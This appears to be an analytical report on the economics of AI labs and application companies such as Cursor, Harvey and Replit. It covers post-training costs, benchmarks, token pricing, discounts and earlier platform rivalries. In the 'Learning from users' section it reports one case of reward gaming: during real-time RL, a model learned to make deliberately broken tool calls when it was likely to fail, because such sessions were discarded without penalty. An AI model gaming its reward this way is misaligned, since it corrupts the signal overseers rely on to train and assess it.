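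Cursor's runs were much larger. In Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson says the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 and Cursor's own training for the rest. An unsigned analysis from Synopticon Research estimates that Moonshot spent about $8.8 million on computing for the base and that Cursor added $26 million to $35 million. The lower figure is consistent with Robinson's account. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started from the same base, and Cursor's *Composer* puts the company's own share of the computing at 85%.

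| Project | Cost of computing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey's Tenet | about $1.3 million | Harvey's chip count, at an assumed $6 an hour |
| Composer 2 | $26 million to $35 million | Synopticon Research's estimate |
| Composer 2.5 | about $50 million | Same base cost, with Cursor's share at 85% |
| Cursor's next model, with SpaceX | about $590 million | Ten times the total for Composer 2.5, base included |
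| Anthropic's research, first half of 2026 | $4.4 billion to $6.5 billion | The 27 to 40 cents per dollar of revenue estimated earlier |

By these figures, Anthropic spent about as much on research computing every day as Cursor spent in total on its additional training for Composer 2. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic's figure includes experiments and failures, while Cursor's covers only the training that went into the finished model. Cassano said Cursor had tens of thousands of chips and the big labs had millions. Even 10,000 chips running all year cost about $200 million at SemiAnalysis' ownership cost, though some of Cursor's chips were serving customers.

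Spending on post-training pays for itself quickly at a company with a large token bill. Cursor spent $1.23 for each dollar of revenue in the quarter to January. At that rate, earning the $770 million of revenue in its last financial year would have cost about $950 million. A model that cut the bill by a fifth would have saved about $190 million a year, covering even the $50 million in a little over three months.

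A smaller company such as Spellbook can afford Harvey's approach to post-training, provided that the model stays useful for a year, but not Cursor's. By the earlier estimate, Spellbook's contract reviews use about $413,000 of tokens a month. If its own model halved that, the savings would cover the computing cost of a run like Harvey's in about six months, or in about a year if the experts and engineers cost as much as the computing. Recovering the cost of a run like the one for Cursor's Composer 2 would take more than ten years.

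Even Cursor could not pre-train a competitive model from scratch. The $590 million in the table is about three-quarters of Cursor's revenue in its last financial year. When it announced its partnership with SpaceX in April, Cursor said it had been "bottlenecked by compute". 虎嗅网's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reports that Cursor's next model would have more than 1.5 trillion parameters, train on over 100,000 chips and no longer use Kimi as its base. In July, SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, according to Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026).

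### Composer against the labs' models

The table compares Cursor's models with the labs' models at the time, as reported by Cursor. CursorBench is Cursor's private test, while SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench are public tests of coding agents. Cursor made CursorBench harder between March and May, so its scores are comparable only within the same month.

| Model | Month | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
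|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base | March 2026 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |
| Composer 2 | May 2026 | 52.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | 63.2 | 79.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 61.6 to 64.8 | 80.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 59.2 to 64.3 | 77.8 | 82.7 |

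The ranges for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 run from their default settings to the highest settings that Cursor lists.

Cursor's training improved Kimi most on Cursor's own test, where the resulting model, Composer 2, scored 25 points higher. The gains were 14 points on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Moonshot reports a SWE-bench score of 73.0 for Kimi, higher than Cursor measured, which would reduce the gain on that benchmark to less than one point. GPT-5.5 was still 13 points ahead of Composer 2.5 on Terminal-Bench.

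Composer's scores on the private test are decent evidence that it works well for people who use Cursor, but weak evidence about programming in general. The tasks come from Cursor engineers' real sessions, and the typical one requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests. The requests are also short and vague, as real ones often are. However, Cursor chose the tasks and trained Composer in the same software that it uses for testing. Public tests are flawed too, because their answers leak into training data.

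Cassano's explanation is that a model's weights, like a storage drive, can hold only so much, and Cursor uses that capacity for one job. His interviewer objected that general models have usually overtaken specialised ones as they grew. Cassano replied that the labs' big models are partly specialised too, because the labs train them on a lot of code. In the table's results, Cursor's specialised model matched Anthropic's best model at the time and lost to OpenAI's on the hardest public test.

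Composer 2.5's clearer advantage is its price of $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written, a tenth of Opus 4.7's list price. The benchmark firm Artificial Analysis, which Cursor quotes, ranked it third among coding agents, at a tenth to a sixtieth of the cost of the higher-effort Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 agents ahead of it. But Cursor's default is a faster version, which costs $3 and $15, only 40% less than Opus 4.7. The standard version costs less than Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.6, the next model in the series that Composer builds on, so Cursor may be accepting a thin margin on Composer. If so, some of the saving comes from Cursor's owners rather than from the training.

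### Learning from users

An application company's users can also provide training data. Cursor's autocomplete handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

Cursor does something similar with Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version for mistakes and releases it. When Cursor tried this on Composer 1.5, the number of edits that users kept rose 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell 3.13% and the delay before an answer fell 10.3%.

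These are modest gains for a company with so many users. Cursor also had to fix flaws in its scoring. At first it threw away sessions in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, since they carried no penalty. Cassano also pointed out that the method can improve a good model but can't create one, because people have to be using a model already before it can learn from them.

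Cursor's case is relevant to the argument that a lab's data will always be better. Its records were valuable enough for SpaceX to want them, and they helped Cursor tune its model to its product. But Anthropic and OpenAI run their own coding products and could collect the same kind of data. A company in a field where the labs have few users could more plausibly claim to have better data, although Harvey, the best example, can't train on its clients' files.

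### How long a specialised model stays ahead

A common objection to training a specialised model is that the next frontier model will make it obsolete. Harvey's first attempt supports the objection.

According to OpenAI, Harvey tried fine-tuning OpenAI's models through the public API and having them look up cases in a database. Neither was good enough for case-law research, so Harvey worked with OpenAI to train a custom model. LawNext's *Harvey AI to move out of early access phase* (2024) reports that the two companies had covered American case law by May 2024 and were adding other countries. In August, Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) reported that the company's models scored well above public models on its own test of legal work.

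By May 2025, Harvey had reported that seven general models beat the system it tested in August 2024. Sacra's *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025) lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 3, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 among the models that had overtaken Harvey's own. Harvey's lead had lasted nine months at most. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that the general models of 2024 scored about 60% on the test and their successors about 90%. Some of that improvement came from Harvey, which had adapted the general models to its software before testing them.

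Composer's lead over Anthropic's models lasted even less time. In March, Composer 2 was 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 on CursorBench. By May, on a harder version of the benchmark, Composer 2 was 9 points behind Opus 4.7 at its default setting. Composer 2.5 regained the lead by less than 2 points, after Cursor had spent perhaps $50 million on computing. An application company that wants to match the best model has to keep paying for new training, just as a lab does, although it pays far less each time.

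Composer's cost advantage lasted longer. In December, seven months after Composer 2.5 came out, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol still cost four times as much as it did at list price. They are much newer and probably better, so some customers will pay the difference. But better models don't make a cheap one less useful for the routine edits that Cursor gives Composer.

Harvey's second attempt aimed at this kind of advantage. Fireworks AI's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* reports that Tenet, the post-trained model, met every criterion on 19.7% of the test tasks, compared with 10.8% for unmodified Kimi K3. The cost per task was almost the same, $5.92 against $5.62, so the cost per fully correct task fell from about $52 to $30. A lawyer still has to check all the work, because four out of five tasks fail on at least one point.

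On Mercor's test of corporate legal work, Tenet scored 74.0%, while Kimi K3's published score was 58.8%. But when Harvey ran unmodified Kimi K3 in its own software, the model scored 67.5%. More than half of the 15-point gain therefore came from the software around the model rather than from training. That software costs much less to build than a trained model and works with any base model.

Training for narrower tasks gave larger gains. Harvey trained the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to pull facts out of thousands of documents and put them in a table. The trained model's answers scored 3.6 points higher than those of the strongest alternatives, and its citations scored 12.1 points higher, at about a tenth of the cost per table cell. For reviewing documents before a merger, new software raised the share of criteria GLM-5.2 met to 46.1%, and training the model to use that software raised it to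 60.1%. No other system Harvey tested met more than 43.8%.

Harvey called Tenet a research preview and said it needed more computing power to bring this work into production. Tenet can't explain all of the recovery in Harvey's gross margin if customers were still mostly using other models. Sending work to cheaper models without training them further may have mattered more.

Activant Capital found that customers' fine-tuned models account for 95% of Fireworks' tokens, which suggests that companies still use customised models and that new frontier models don't quickly make them pointless. But Fireworks specialises in customised models, and a few very large customers, such as Cursor, could generate most of that volume. The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says new specialised coding models have become rarer as Claude Code and Codex have taken the market, but it presents Cursor as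 proof that there is still room for them.

Larger companies keep making them too. *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese video company Kuaishou trained its coding model in four similar stages. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a score of 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified for the next version, against 80.8% for Opus 4.6. These scores are weak evidence of how close the two models are in practice, since the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the same test, according to Cursor's report.

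### What a specialist still depends on

A company that adapts an open-weight model depends on another developer to keep releasing good ones. Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5 used the same Kimi base, and Harvey's new models start from the Chinese models Kimi, GLM and Qwen. If these developers stopped releasing weights, both companies could keep the versions they had, but their additional training would have to make up for an ageing base. Unmodified Kimi K3 passed more than half as many of Harvey's test tasks as Tenet did, so a large part of Tenet's ability came free from Moonshot, which develops Kimi.

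Licences can limit this too. Kimi K3's licence allows companies to build models on it, but a company that offers models as a service and earns more than $20 million in any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. The Next Web points out that Harvey, which makes a legal assistant, has annualized revenue of more than $350 million, but whether its product counts as a model service depends on the licence's wording. Fireworks, which sells access to models, more clearly fits the description. Cursor uses Kimi through Fireworks under what Moonshot calls an "authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

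That statement came after a developer found Kimi's name in Cursor's software. Cursor hadn't mentioned Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and its co-founder Aman Sanger later admitted the omission. Some customers care where a model comes from. The Next Web notes that a European law firm using Tenet would rely on documentation that originates in Beijing.

Under European law, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes legally responsible as the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. As a guide, the European Commission treats a change as significant if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Harvey's training almost certainly used far less, so most of the obligations stay with Moonshot. Cursor added about three times the base model's compute for Composer 2 and nearly six times for Composer 2.5, so by that measure it would have to meet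 a provider's obligations itself.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms have long barred customers from using their models' output to train competing models. An application company that has paid for millions of good answers from Claude can't use them to fine-tune its own model, at least if that model competes with Anthropic's. It has to pay experts, use public data or generate examples with open-weight models, whose licences are usually looser. Harvey says it chose Kimi 2.6 to grade Tenet's work because it compared well with more expensive frontier models. The choice also kept the labs' output out of that part of the training.

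Cursor also still relies on the labs, even though it has its own model. SpaceX has renamed the product Grok Build, and AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that it still offers Anthropic's and Google's models. OpenAI's models also remain available, because OpenAI postponed the 12 November cut-off without setting a new date.

A company can avoid relying on open-weight developers by paying a lab to fine-tune one of the lab's models, as Harvey did in 2024. The company needs no chips or training engineers of its own, but it still pays the lab's price for every token, including the margin that gives the lab its cost advantage.

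Qian and colleagues model this arrangement mathematically, with one lab that charges two competing companies for fine-tuning and for using the resulting models. The companies decide how much to spend on improving their products and what to charge. In the model, customers and the lab always gain when computing gets cheaper, but the two companies' profits can fall. Earlier research on other information technology suggests that this happens because cheaper computing can push rivals into an expensive race for quality, in which neither gets ahead if both improve by the same amount. Measures that make the companies compete harder on quality also raise the lab's profits and lower theirs, while more competition on price can do the opposite.

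The model has only one lab, so the application companies can't threaten to switch to a rival or an open-weight model. Having that option would probably help them by limiting what the lab could charge. The model also assumes that the lab doesn't sell its own product to the same customers. Including a lab that does, such as Anthropic with its legal tools, would probably hurt the application companies.

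## How far rival labs and open-weight models hold prices down

Qian and colleagues model a market with only one lab, so its customers cannot switch to a competitor. But Replit, an app-building company, had an alternative to Anthropic. OpenAI offered it a discount of more than 30% in 2026, and Parekh reports that moving from Anthropic's models took a few hours of code changes and a few days of work on the products.

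If every application company could do the same, competition should push token prices towards the cost of serving and remove most of the labs' advantage. Prices for ordinary work fell a long way in 2026, but prices for the best models did not.

### Cheaper models and a dearer best model

Anthropic's prices went both up and down within a few months. The last column of the table gives the cost of the coding session from the earlier price comparison.

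| Date | Model | Reading, per million | Writing, per million | The coding session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's best | $5 | $25 | $3.48 |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $2.24 |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, now its best | $8 | $40 | $3.94 |

A customer satisfied with Opus 4.7 in May paid 36% less for the session after moving to Opus 5.5. About two-thirds of the saving came from Anthropic's 60% cut to the price of rereading cached text, according to 智东西's *曝OpenAI拿下超6.7亿年单* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

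For a customer who always bought the best model Anthropic sold to the public, the list price rose 60% with the move from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.2. The session cost only 13% more, again because cached text had become cheaper. Work that involves little rereading, such as answering questions about documents the model has not seen before, cost the full 60% more.

The steepest price cuts were on cheap models. OpenAI lowered the API price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July. It attributed the cut to running the model more efficiently, not to new computing power (Forlini, 2026, *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*). Three weeks later, Replit made Luna the default for its $20 and $100 subscribers, whose requests to Luna no longer count against their plan's budget. Replit's agent passes harder tasks to a stronger model, then returns to Luna.

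For a company that charges a flat fee, such a cut can decide whether a customer is profitable. If a $20-a-month subscriber's routine requests cost Replit $15 a month at the old price (an invented figure), they would cost $3 at the new one, leaving $17 instead of $5 for other costs and profit.

Average prices follow a similar pattern. Nicolas's figures for OpenRouter imply that the average closed model cost about $1.21 per million tokens in January 2026 and 52 cents in October, while the average open-weight model fell from about 28 cents to 8 cents. These averages depend on which models customers buy, so they also fall when customers move to smaller models.

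### OpenAI's discounts

Replit had bought mostly from Anthropic and planned to stay, but Anthropic would renew an earlier discount only if Replit committed to spending more. OpenAI then won a contract with Replit worth over $100 million a year. If Replit pays $100 million after a 30% discount, the discount saves it about $43 million a year.

Other customers moved too. CodeRabbit, which reviews code and spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, bought mainly from Anthropic in the spring and mainly from OpenAI by October, according to Parekh. Rippling, which makes software for personnel departments, changed the models its own engineers use. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* gives the shares of their coding work:

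| Rippling's coding work | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 57% | 18% |
| OpenAI's models | 16% | 52% |
| All others | 27% | 30% |

Rippling's chief executive said the company was trying to cut costs and that OpenAI was cheaper. Nearly all the work Rippling moved from Anthropic went to OpenAI, since the share of all other suppliers, including open-weight models, rose by only three points. In this case a rival lab provided the cheaper alternative that people usually expect from open-weight models.

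Anthropic responded by launching Opus 5.5 at a lower price. Customers on OpenRouter, who had been spending more on OpenAI's models, then spent about twice as much on Anthropic's. Both the earlier move to OpenAI and the move to Anthropic came within weeks of a change in price or quality.

Anthropic says price cuts and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by roughly $600 million. Without that reduction, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, based on the figures Nolan reports. But Opus 5.5 came out only nine days before the end of the quarter, so most of the effect of its lower price will show up in the fourth quarter.

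A 30% discount is large, but the buyer still pays far more than the lab's cost. The table uses an assumed serving cost to the lab of 30 cents per dollar of list price, based on the 70% margins estimated earlier. The last two columns use the earlier examples of a $100 product whose tokens cost $10 or $80 at list price.

| Buyer's discount | Buyer pays per $1 of list price | Lab's serving margin | Cost gap, tokens $10 of $100 | Cost gap, tokens $80 of $100 |
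|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | 70% | $7.00 | $56 |
| 15% | $0.85 | 65% | $5.50 | $44 |
| 30% | $0.70 | 57% | $4.00 | $32 |
| 40% | $0.60 | 50% | $3.00 | $24 |
| 50% | $0.50 | 40% | $2.00 | $16 |

With a 30% discount, a company that spends little on tokens has almost no cost gap left. One that sells heavy agent use still faces a gap of $32 on a $100 product, which it can't close by running its own business better. It also has to use fewer tokens or a cheaper model. Replit takes the discount and sends easy work to Luna, a cheaper model.

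The gap could be smaller at OpenAI than the table shows. If OpenAI's recent price cuts reduced its margin and didn't reflect lower costs, serving costs it more than 30 cents per dollar of list price, and Replit may be paying close to OpenAI's cost. OpenAI's explanation of the Luna cut suggests that costs did fall for that model, but it hasn't published enough to show whether they fell for the others.

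### Discounts that sell the lab's own product

Some of OpenAI's offers would not help an application company. OpenAI offered DataCamp, a training company and a large buyer of Anthropic's models, 40% off the models it uses to develop its own software, provided that its programmers used Codex instead of Claude Code and similar tools. In late October DataCamp was still considering the offer and was asking for the same discount on the tokens in the product it sells, according to 智东西. The cost of those product tokens determines whether an application company can match a lab's price. The condition also excludes independent coding tools as well as Anthropic's.

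DataCamp's chief executive thought that switching could cut the cost of the company's product by 80% to 90%. For a 40% discount to produce that saving, the same work would also have to cost only a sixth to a third as much at OpenAI's list prices as at Anthropic's. OpenAI's Sol costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, so the estimate only works with a model cheaper than Sol or with fewer tokens.

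Atomicwork, which automates IT support, began training new engineers on Codex after getting free credits from OpenAI and from Khosla Ventures, a large investor in OpenAI. It expects to spend almost $300,000 on Codex this year, up from nearly nothing, and about $2 million on Claude Code. Codex would then account for about 13% of its spending on the two tools.

After an American bank started moving some of its work to Claude, OpenAI let it double its ChatGPT accounts to 500 for the same fee of about $40,000 a year. That is $6.67 per account per month, compared with a usual price of more than $20. An application company selling this bank a writing assistant for its marketing staff would now have to compete with a price set by the rivalry between two labs.

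The labs' subscriptions changed in the same way. At the end of October, OpenAI doubled the allowance for coding and other agent work on its $100 and $500 plans, and Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, which it renamed Ultra. Competition between labs therefore lowers both an application company's costs and the price it can charge, and the company gains only if its costs fall further.

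### Lindy, Coinbase and the open-weight models

Lindy, which makes AI assistants, went further than Replit. It moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model, and said the change saved millions of dollars and improved results on many of its main tasks. These are Lindy's own claims, and companies that switched and then went back have less reason to announce it. Still, the switch shows that an application company can sometimes do without a frontier lab.

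The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase kept its suppliers but sends prompts to cheaper models where it can. It said this had kept its costs roughly flat in some cases while its token use grew exponentially. If its usage doubled at a constant cost, its average price per token halved. Coinbase spent the saving on more tokens, which helps explain why the labs' revenue can grow while customers look for cheaper models.

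How well open-weight models substitute for closed ones depends on how far behind they are. Nicolas puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, gives a rough check on that figure. The benchmark firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its general index and comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to the references in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 in May, so Kimi K3 was at least two months behind on that index.

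The difference in price is much larger than the difference in time. On OpenRouter, closed models cost 6.2 times as much per token as open-weight ones in October. For whole jobs the ratio can be higher. Harvey ran 100 legal tasks for $84 on an open-weight Kimi model that it had trained further, and for $954 on Opus. The Kimi model met every criterion on 15% of the tasks and Opus on 14%, so each fully correct task cost $5.60 with Kimi and $68 with Opus. Harvey chose the tasks and trained the cheaper model for this kind of work, so other companies should expect a smaller advantage.

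Open-weight models have a small share of paid use. Nicolas estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI take 86% of corporate AI spending, which leaves at most 14% for everyone else, including Google, down from 33% a year earlier. But share of spending understates how much cheap models are used. At a price ratio of 6.2 to 1, open-weight models could process half of all tokens and still account for only 14% of spending.

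Meta's open-weight model Muse Spark Open, released in October, has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Patience thinks it will be good enough for many of the buyers Meta needs for its closed model, Muse Wonder. If so, even a developer's own open release can limit what the developer charges for its best model.

### A low price that few people pay

As the comparison of GLM 5.2 with Opus showed, a cheap model can hold a price down without selling anything. With the cost of switching included, the most a lab can charge a customer for a job is roughly:

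> cost of the alternative + value of the better answer + cost of switching

Suppose an open-weight model does a job for $2, the lab's better answer is worth $5 more to the customer, and switching would cost the customer $1 per job. The lab can then charge up to $8. If it has been charging $10, it has to cut its price or lose the customer. At a little under $8, nobody switches, so the open-weight model's share stays at zero even though its availability saves each customer about $2 a job. If the next open-weight release halves the value of the lab's advantage to $2.50, the limit falls to $5.50.

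The small share of spending that goes to open-weight models therefore doesn't show that they have no effect on prices. But the effect is hard to prove, because a price cut made to keep customers from switching to open-weight models looks the same as one made to attract a rival lab's customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic were competing hard throughout 2026. Forlini describes Luna's price cut as part of a wider trend and gives both competition among American labs and cheap Chinese models as reasons for it.

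Cheap alternatives stop holding down a lab's price when most buyers value the better answer highly. Suppose 90 of 100 customers would pay up to $53 a job before leaving, and the other ten would pay up to $8. A lab with a single price earns $4,770 by charging $53 and losing the ten, but only $800 by charging $8 and keeping everyone. A lab with several models can do better by selling a cheap model to the ten and its best model to the 90. That would produce the pattern seen in 2026, when prices fell for ordinary models and rose for the best ones.

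Only rival frontier labs really limit prices for customers who need the best model. Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57 on the index that Artificial Analysis published on 27 October. The gap was wider on its test of real coding tasks, at 46% to 42%. Labs this close should be able to take customers from each other by cutting prices, and OpenAI has done so in private contracts. But Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same list price.

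Shortages also weaken the limit that rivals place on prices. A customer can't move its work to a supplier with no spare machines, and a lab that can sell everything it produces has no reason to cut its price. Anthropic has been short of computing power for most of 2026, which Parekh gives as one reason it can be strict about discounts. It arranges long-term capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so machines it ordered in September 2026 will start work between September 2027 and March 2028. Until then, it has to meet extra demand with more expensive short-term rentals. Open-weight models don't avoid the shortage, since hosts run them on the same kinds of chip.

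OpenAI's position may be different. It expected to spend much more on computing this year than it took in, and if some of that capacity would otherwise sit idle, selling it at a discount would make sense even without any plan to weaken Anthropic. Its public figures don't show how much of its capacity is in use.

### Avoiding the fee or keeping the choice

Competition lets an application company use whichever model is the best value, while a lab's own product usually can't. Xu and colleagues work out when that freedom is worth more than the supplier's fee a lab avoids by using its own model.

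Their model has two periods. In the first, only one lab sells a model. It sets a fee *w* for each unit of use and decides how open to be, which means how much documentation, how many tools and what rights it gives customers for adapting the model. An application company earns θ for each unit of use and chooses how much effort *Q* to put into its product. Users use a better product more, so *Q* also measures use. The company's profit in the first period is:

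> (θ − w)Q − cQ² ÷ (1 + η)

Here *c* is the difficulty of adapting the model and η is the lab's openness. The company does best with Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) ÷ 2c. When the fee is higher, the company builds a worse product because it keeps less of the revenue from each extra user.

In the second period, a rival lab offers an equally capable model at a low fee. The company's experience with the first model lowers the cost of adapting it further, by an amount that depends on *k*, the strength of this learning. The material the first lab published lowers the cost of adapting the rival's model. If both labs charge the same fee, the company stays with the first lab only if kQ is at least as large as η, both taken from the first period.

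Suppose the lab and the application company merge. The fee between them disappears, so the merged firm builds a better product from the start. But it is committed to its own model and can't use the rival's. The table uses invented numbers in these equations: each unit of use brings in $10, the high fee is $4, the low fee is $1, *c* is 1 and η can be at most 1.

| Combined profit of lab and application company | No learning (k = 0) | Strong learning (k = 0.1) |
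|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | $123 | $101 |
| Merged company | $100 | $150 |

Without learning, the merged firm earns more in the first period ($50 against $42) because it pays no fee. It earns much less in the second ($50 against $81) because the separate company switches to the rival's model, which is cheaper to adapt. With strong learning, the merged firm's experience doubles its second-period profit to $100. The separate companies do worse than before because the lab now benefits from keeping its customer, so it publishes less to make the rival's model harder to adopt.

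A lab's own product is like the merged firm. Claude Code pays no fee to Anthropic, but Anthropic has little reason to run it on GPT-6 Astra when Astra is better or cheaper. Replit, which pays a fee, can choose among models. The economic model implies that the lab's position is stronger where a product depends on long experience with one AI model. Replit's switch in a few days and Rippling's in five months suggest that such experience matters little in coding. Spellbook, which measures how consistently each candidate model flags the same contract problems, probably has more to redo when it changes supplier.

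The model treats rival labs' AI models as equally capable, so a company that switches gains only a cheaper model to adapt. In practice, different labs have led at different times, which makes the freedom to choose worth more. However, the baseline also assumes that what the first lab publishes will help customers adopt a rival's AI model but not the first lab's own next one, which may make switching look better than it is.

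Companies can also combine their own models with rivals'. Cursor, under SpaceX, still offers Anthropic's and Google's models. Google's Gemini agent picks either Gemini or Anthropic's Claude for each job, depending on quality and cost. Such a firm avoids the fee when it uses its own model and keeps most of the freedom to use another. In an extension on partial integration, Xu and colleagues find that keeping access to a rival changes the results. A lab willing to sell its competitors' models could therefore take away the application companies' main advantage, though it would have to pay its competitors' margins on those models.

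For products that use many tokens, avoiding a lab's markup currently saves more than being free to choose among models. A lab with a 70% serving margin saves 70 cents on each dollar of list price by using its own model, while Replit saved a little over 30 cents by switching models. Application companies can narrow the gap further by sending easy work to cheaper models, but a lab can do the same with a small model of its own.

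### How long discounts last and who gets them

Anthropic gives large customers about 15% off in exchange for a commitment to spend millions of dollars a year. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic as taking a hard line once customers have spent the amount they committed. The discount then ends, and the customer negotiates a new contract or pays more. OpenAI gives customers until the end of the following month to negotiate. The big cloud companies usually let the discount continue until the contract ends.

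Losing a 15% discount raises the price by about 18%, from 85 cents to a dollar. This hurts fast-growing application companies most because they reach the limit on discounted spending early. Suppose a company commits to spending $10.2 million in a year and uses tokens worth $2 million a month at list price. It pays $1.7 million a month for six months and then reaches the limit. Unless it signs a new contract, it pays $2 million a month for the rest of the year, and its average discount is 7.5%, half what it negotiated.

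Few buyers are large enough to negotiate. According to Rijo, by the end of September about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic over twelve months, and more than 1,900 had spent over $1 million. Two customers provided about a fifth of its revenue in the first half of the year. An application company in its first years usually pays list price or close to it, while its larger competitors pay 15% to 40% less.

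Small buyers gain more from public price cuts. Anyone who used Luna got the 80% reduction, so a company that spent $100,000 a year on it saved $80,000 without negotiating. OpenAI also halved the price of its new models for customers who buy through intermediaries such as OpenRouter and Vercel, which are open to small companies. OpenRouter said the discount led more of its customers to choose OpenAI. Free credits can also help for a while, but Atomicwork got its credits through its investor, and a start-up with other backers may not get them.

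The public cuts are also more likely to last. If they come from cheaper serving, as OpenAI says Luna's did, a lab can keep them without losing money, and rivals with similar costs will stop it from reversing them. Negotiated discounts depend on competition between the two labs. At 40% off, a lab with a 70% margin at list price still covers its serving costs, but it has less left for research, and OpenAI already loses money. In the model of Xu and colleagues, the lab can't return to its high fee in the second period because a rival offers a low one. Replit's discount is safe for the same reason, as long as Anthropic or someone else could take the contract back.

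## How earlier platform owners treated the firms built on them

Replit could set one lab's offer against another's. Most firms that built on earlier platforms couldn't do that, because one company owned the operating system, social network or telephone lines they needed, and often sold a rival product as well. The owners did a lot of damage to these firms, but rarely by having lower costs. People who expect the labs to crush application companies often cite these cases, above all Microsoft's defeat of Netscape.

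### Microsoft, Apple and the social networks

In the late 1980s, Lotus 1-2-3 was the leading spreadsheet on personal computers, and WordPerfect was the leading word processor. Both ran on DOS, Microsoft's operating system. Lotus spent years preparing for OS/2, which Microsoft and IBM were promoting as the successor to DOS, and neither program had a Windows version until 1991. Microsoft's spreadsheet, Excel, had run on Windows since 1987, and from 1990 Microsoft sold it in a cheaper bundle with Word and PowerPoint. IBM bought Lotus in 1995 for $3.5 billion. Novell bought WordPerfect in 1994 and sold it less than two years later for a small fraction of what it had paid.

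Microsoft sold Excel in a bundle with other programs, had a better idea than its competitors of where Windows was going, and controlled which parts of Windows outsiders could use. Lower production costs don't explain Excel's success, since any company can copy its software for almost nothing. Novell sued, saying Microsoft had withdrawn a Windows 95 feature that WordPerfect's programmers were relying on. A federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2013, finding that the company had no duty to keep sharing the feature with a competitor.

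Price mattered more in Netscape's case, because Netscape charged many customers for its browser. Microsoft spent about $100 million a year on Internet Explorer, according to the trial court's findings in the government's antitrust case, and gave it away with Windows. Microsoft could afford to do this because each extra user cost it almost nothing. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, list Netscape among the firms that a platform owner "extinguished". But the appeals court that found against Microsoft in 2001 objected to its restrictions on computer makers and software companies, not to the free price. AOL agreed in 1998 to buy Netscape for $4.2 billion, so Netscape's shareholders did well.

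Apple decides what comes with a Mac and which apps the iPhone's store accepts. In 2002 it released a version of its Sherlock search program that did much of what Watson, a small company's add-on, already did. Developers still say Apple has "Sherlocked" an app when it copies one. An add-on's maker can't easily respond by cutting its price, because Apple's copy is free and already installed. Zhu and Liu write that Apple has also sometimes rejected iPhone apps that compete with its own.

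Zynga made games such as FarmVille, which people played on Facebook and promoted to friends through its news feed. In 2011 Zynga got more than 90% of its revenue through Facebook, and Facebook got about 12% of its own from Zynga. Facebook then cut the number of game posts in the feed, and within a year of listing its shares Zynga had lost about three-quarters of its market value. Facebook, which didn't sell competing games, accepted the loss of revenue to protect other users from posts that annoyed them. Cursor and Anthropic also depended on each other, but Zynga's experience suggests that being a large customer offers limited protection.

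Twitter bought an outside phone app for reading tweets in 2010, made it the official one, and two years later capped new outside apps at 100,000 users each. According to Zhu's *Friends or foes?* (2019), the live-video app Meerkat vanished after Twitter bought its competitor Periscope and cut off Meerkat's access to the data on who follows whom. Meerkat's team then built another video app, Houseparty, which Epic Games bought in 2019.

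### Snowflake and Elastic on Amazon's cloud

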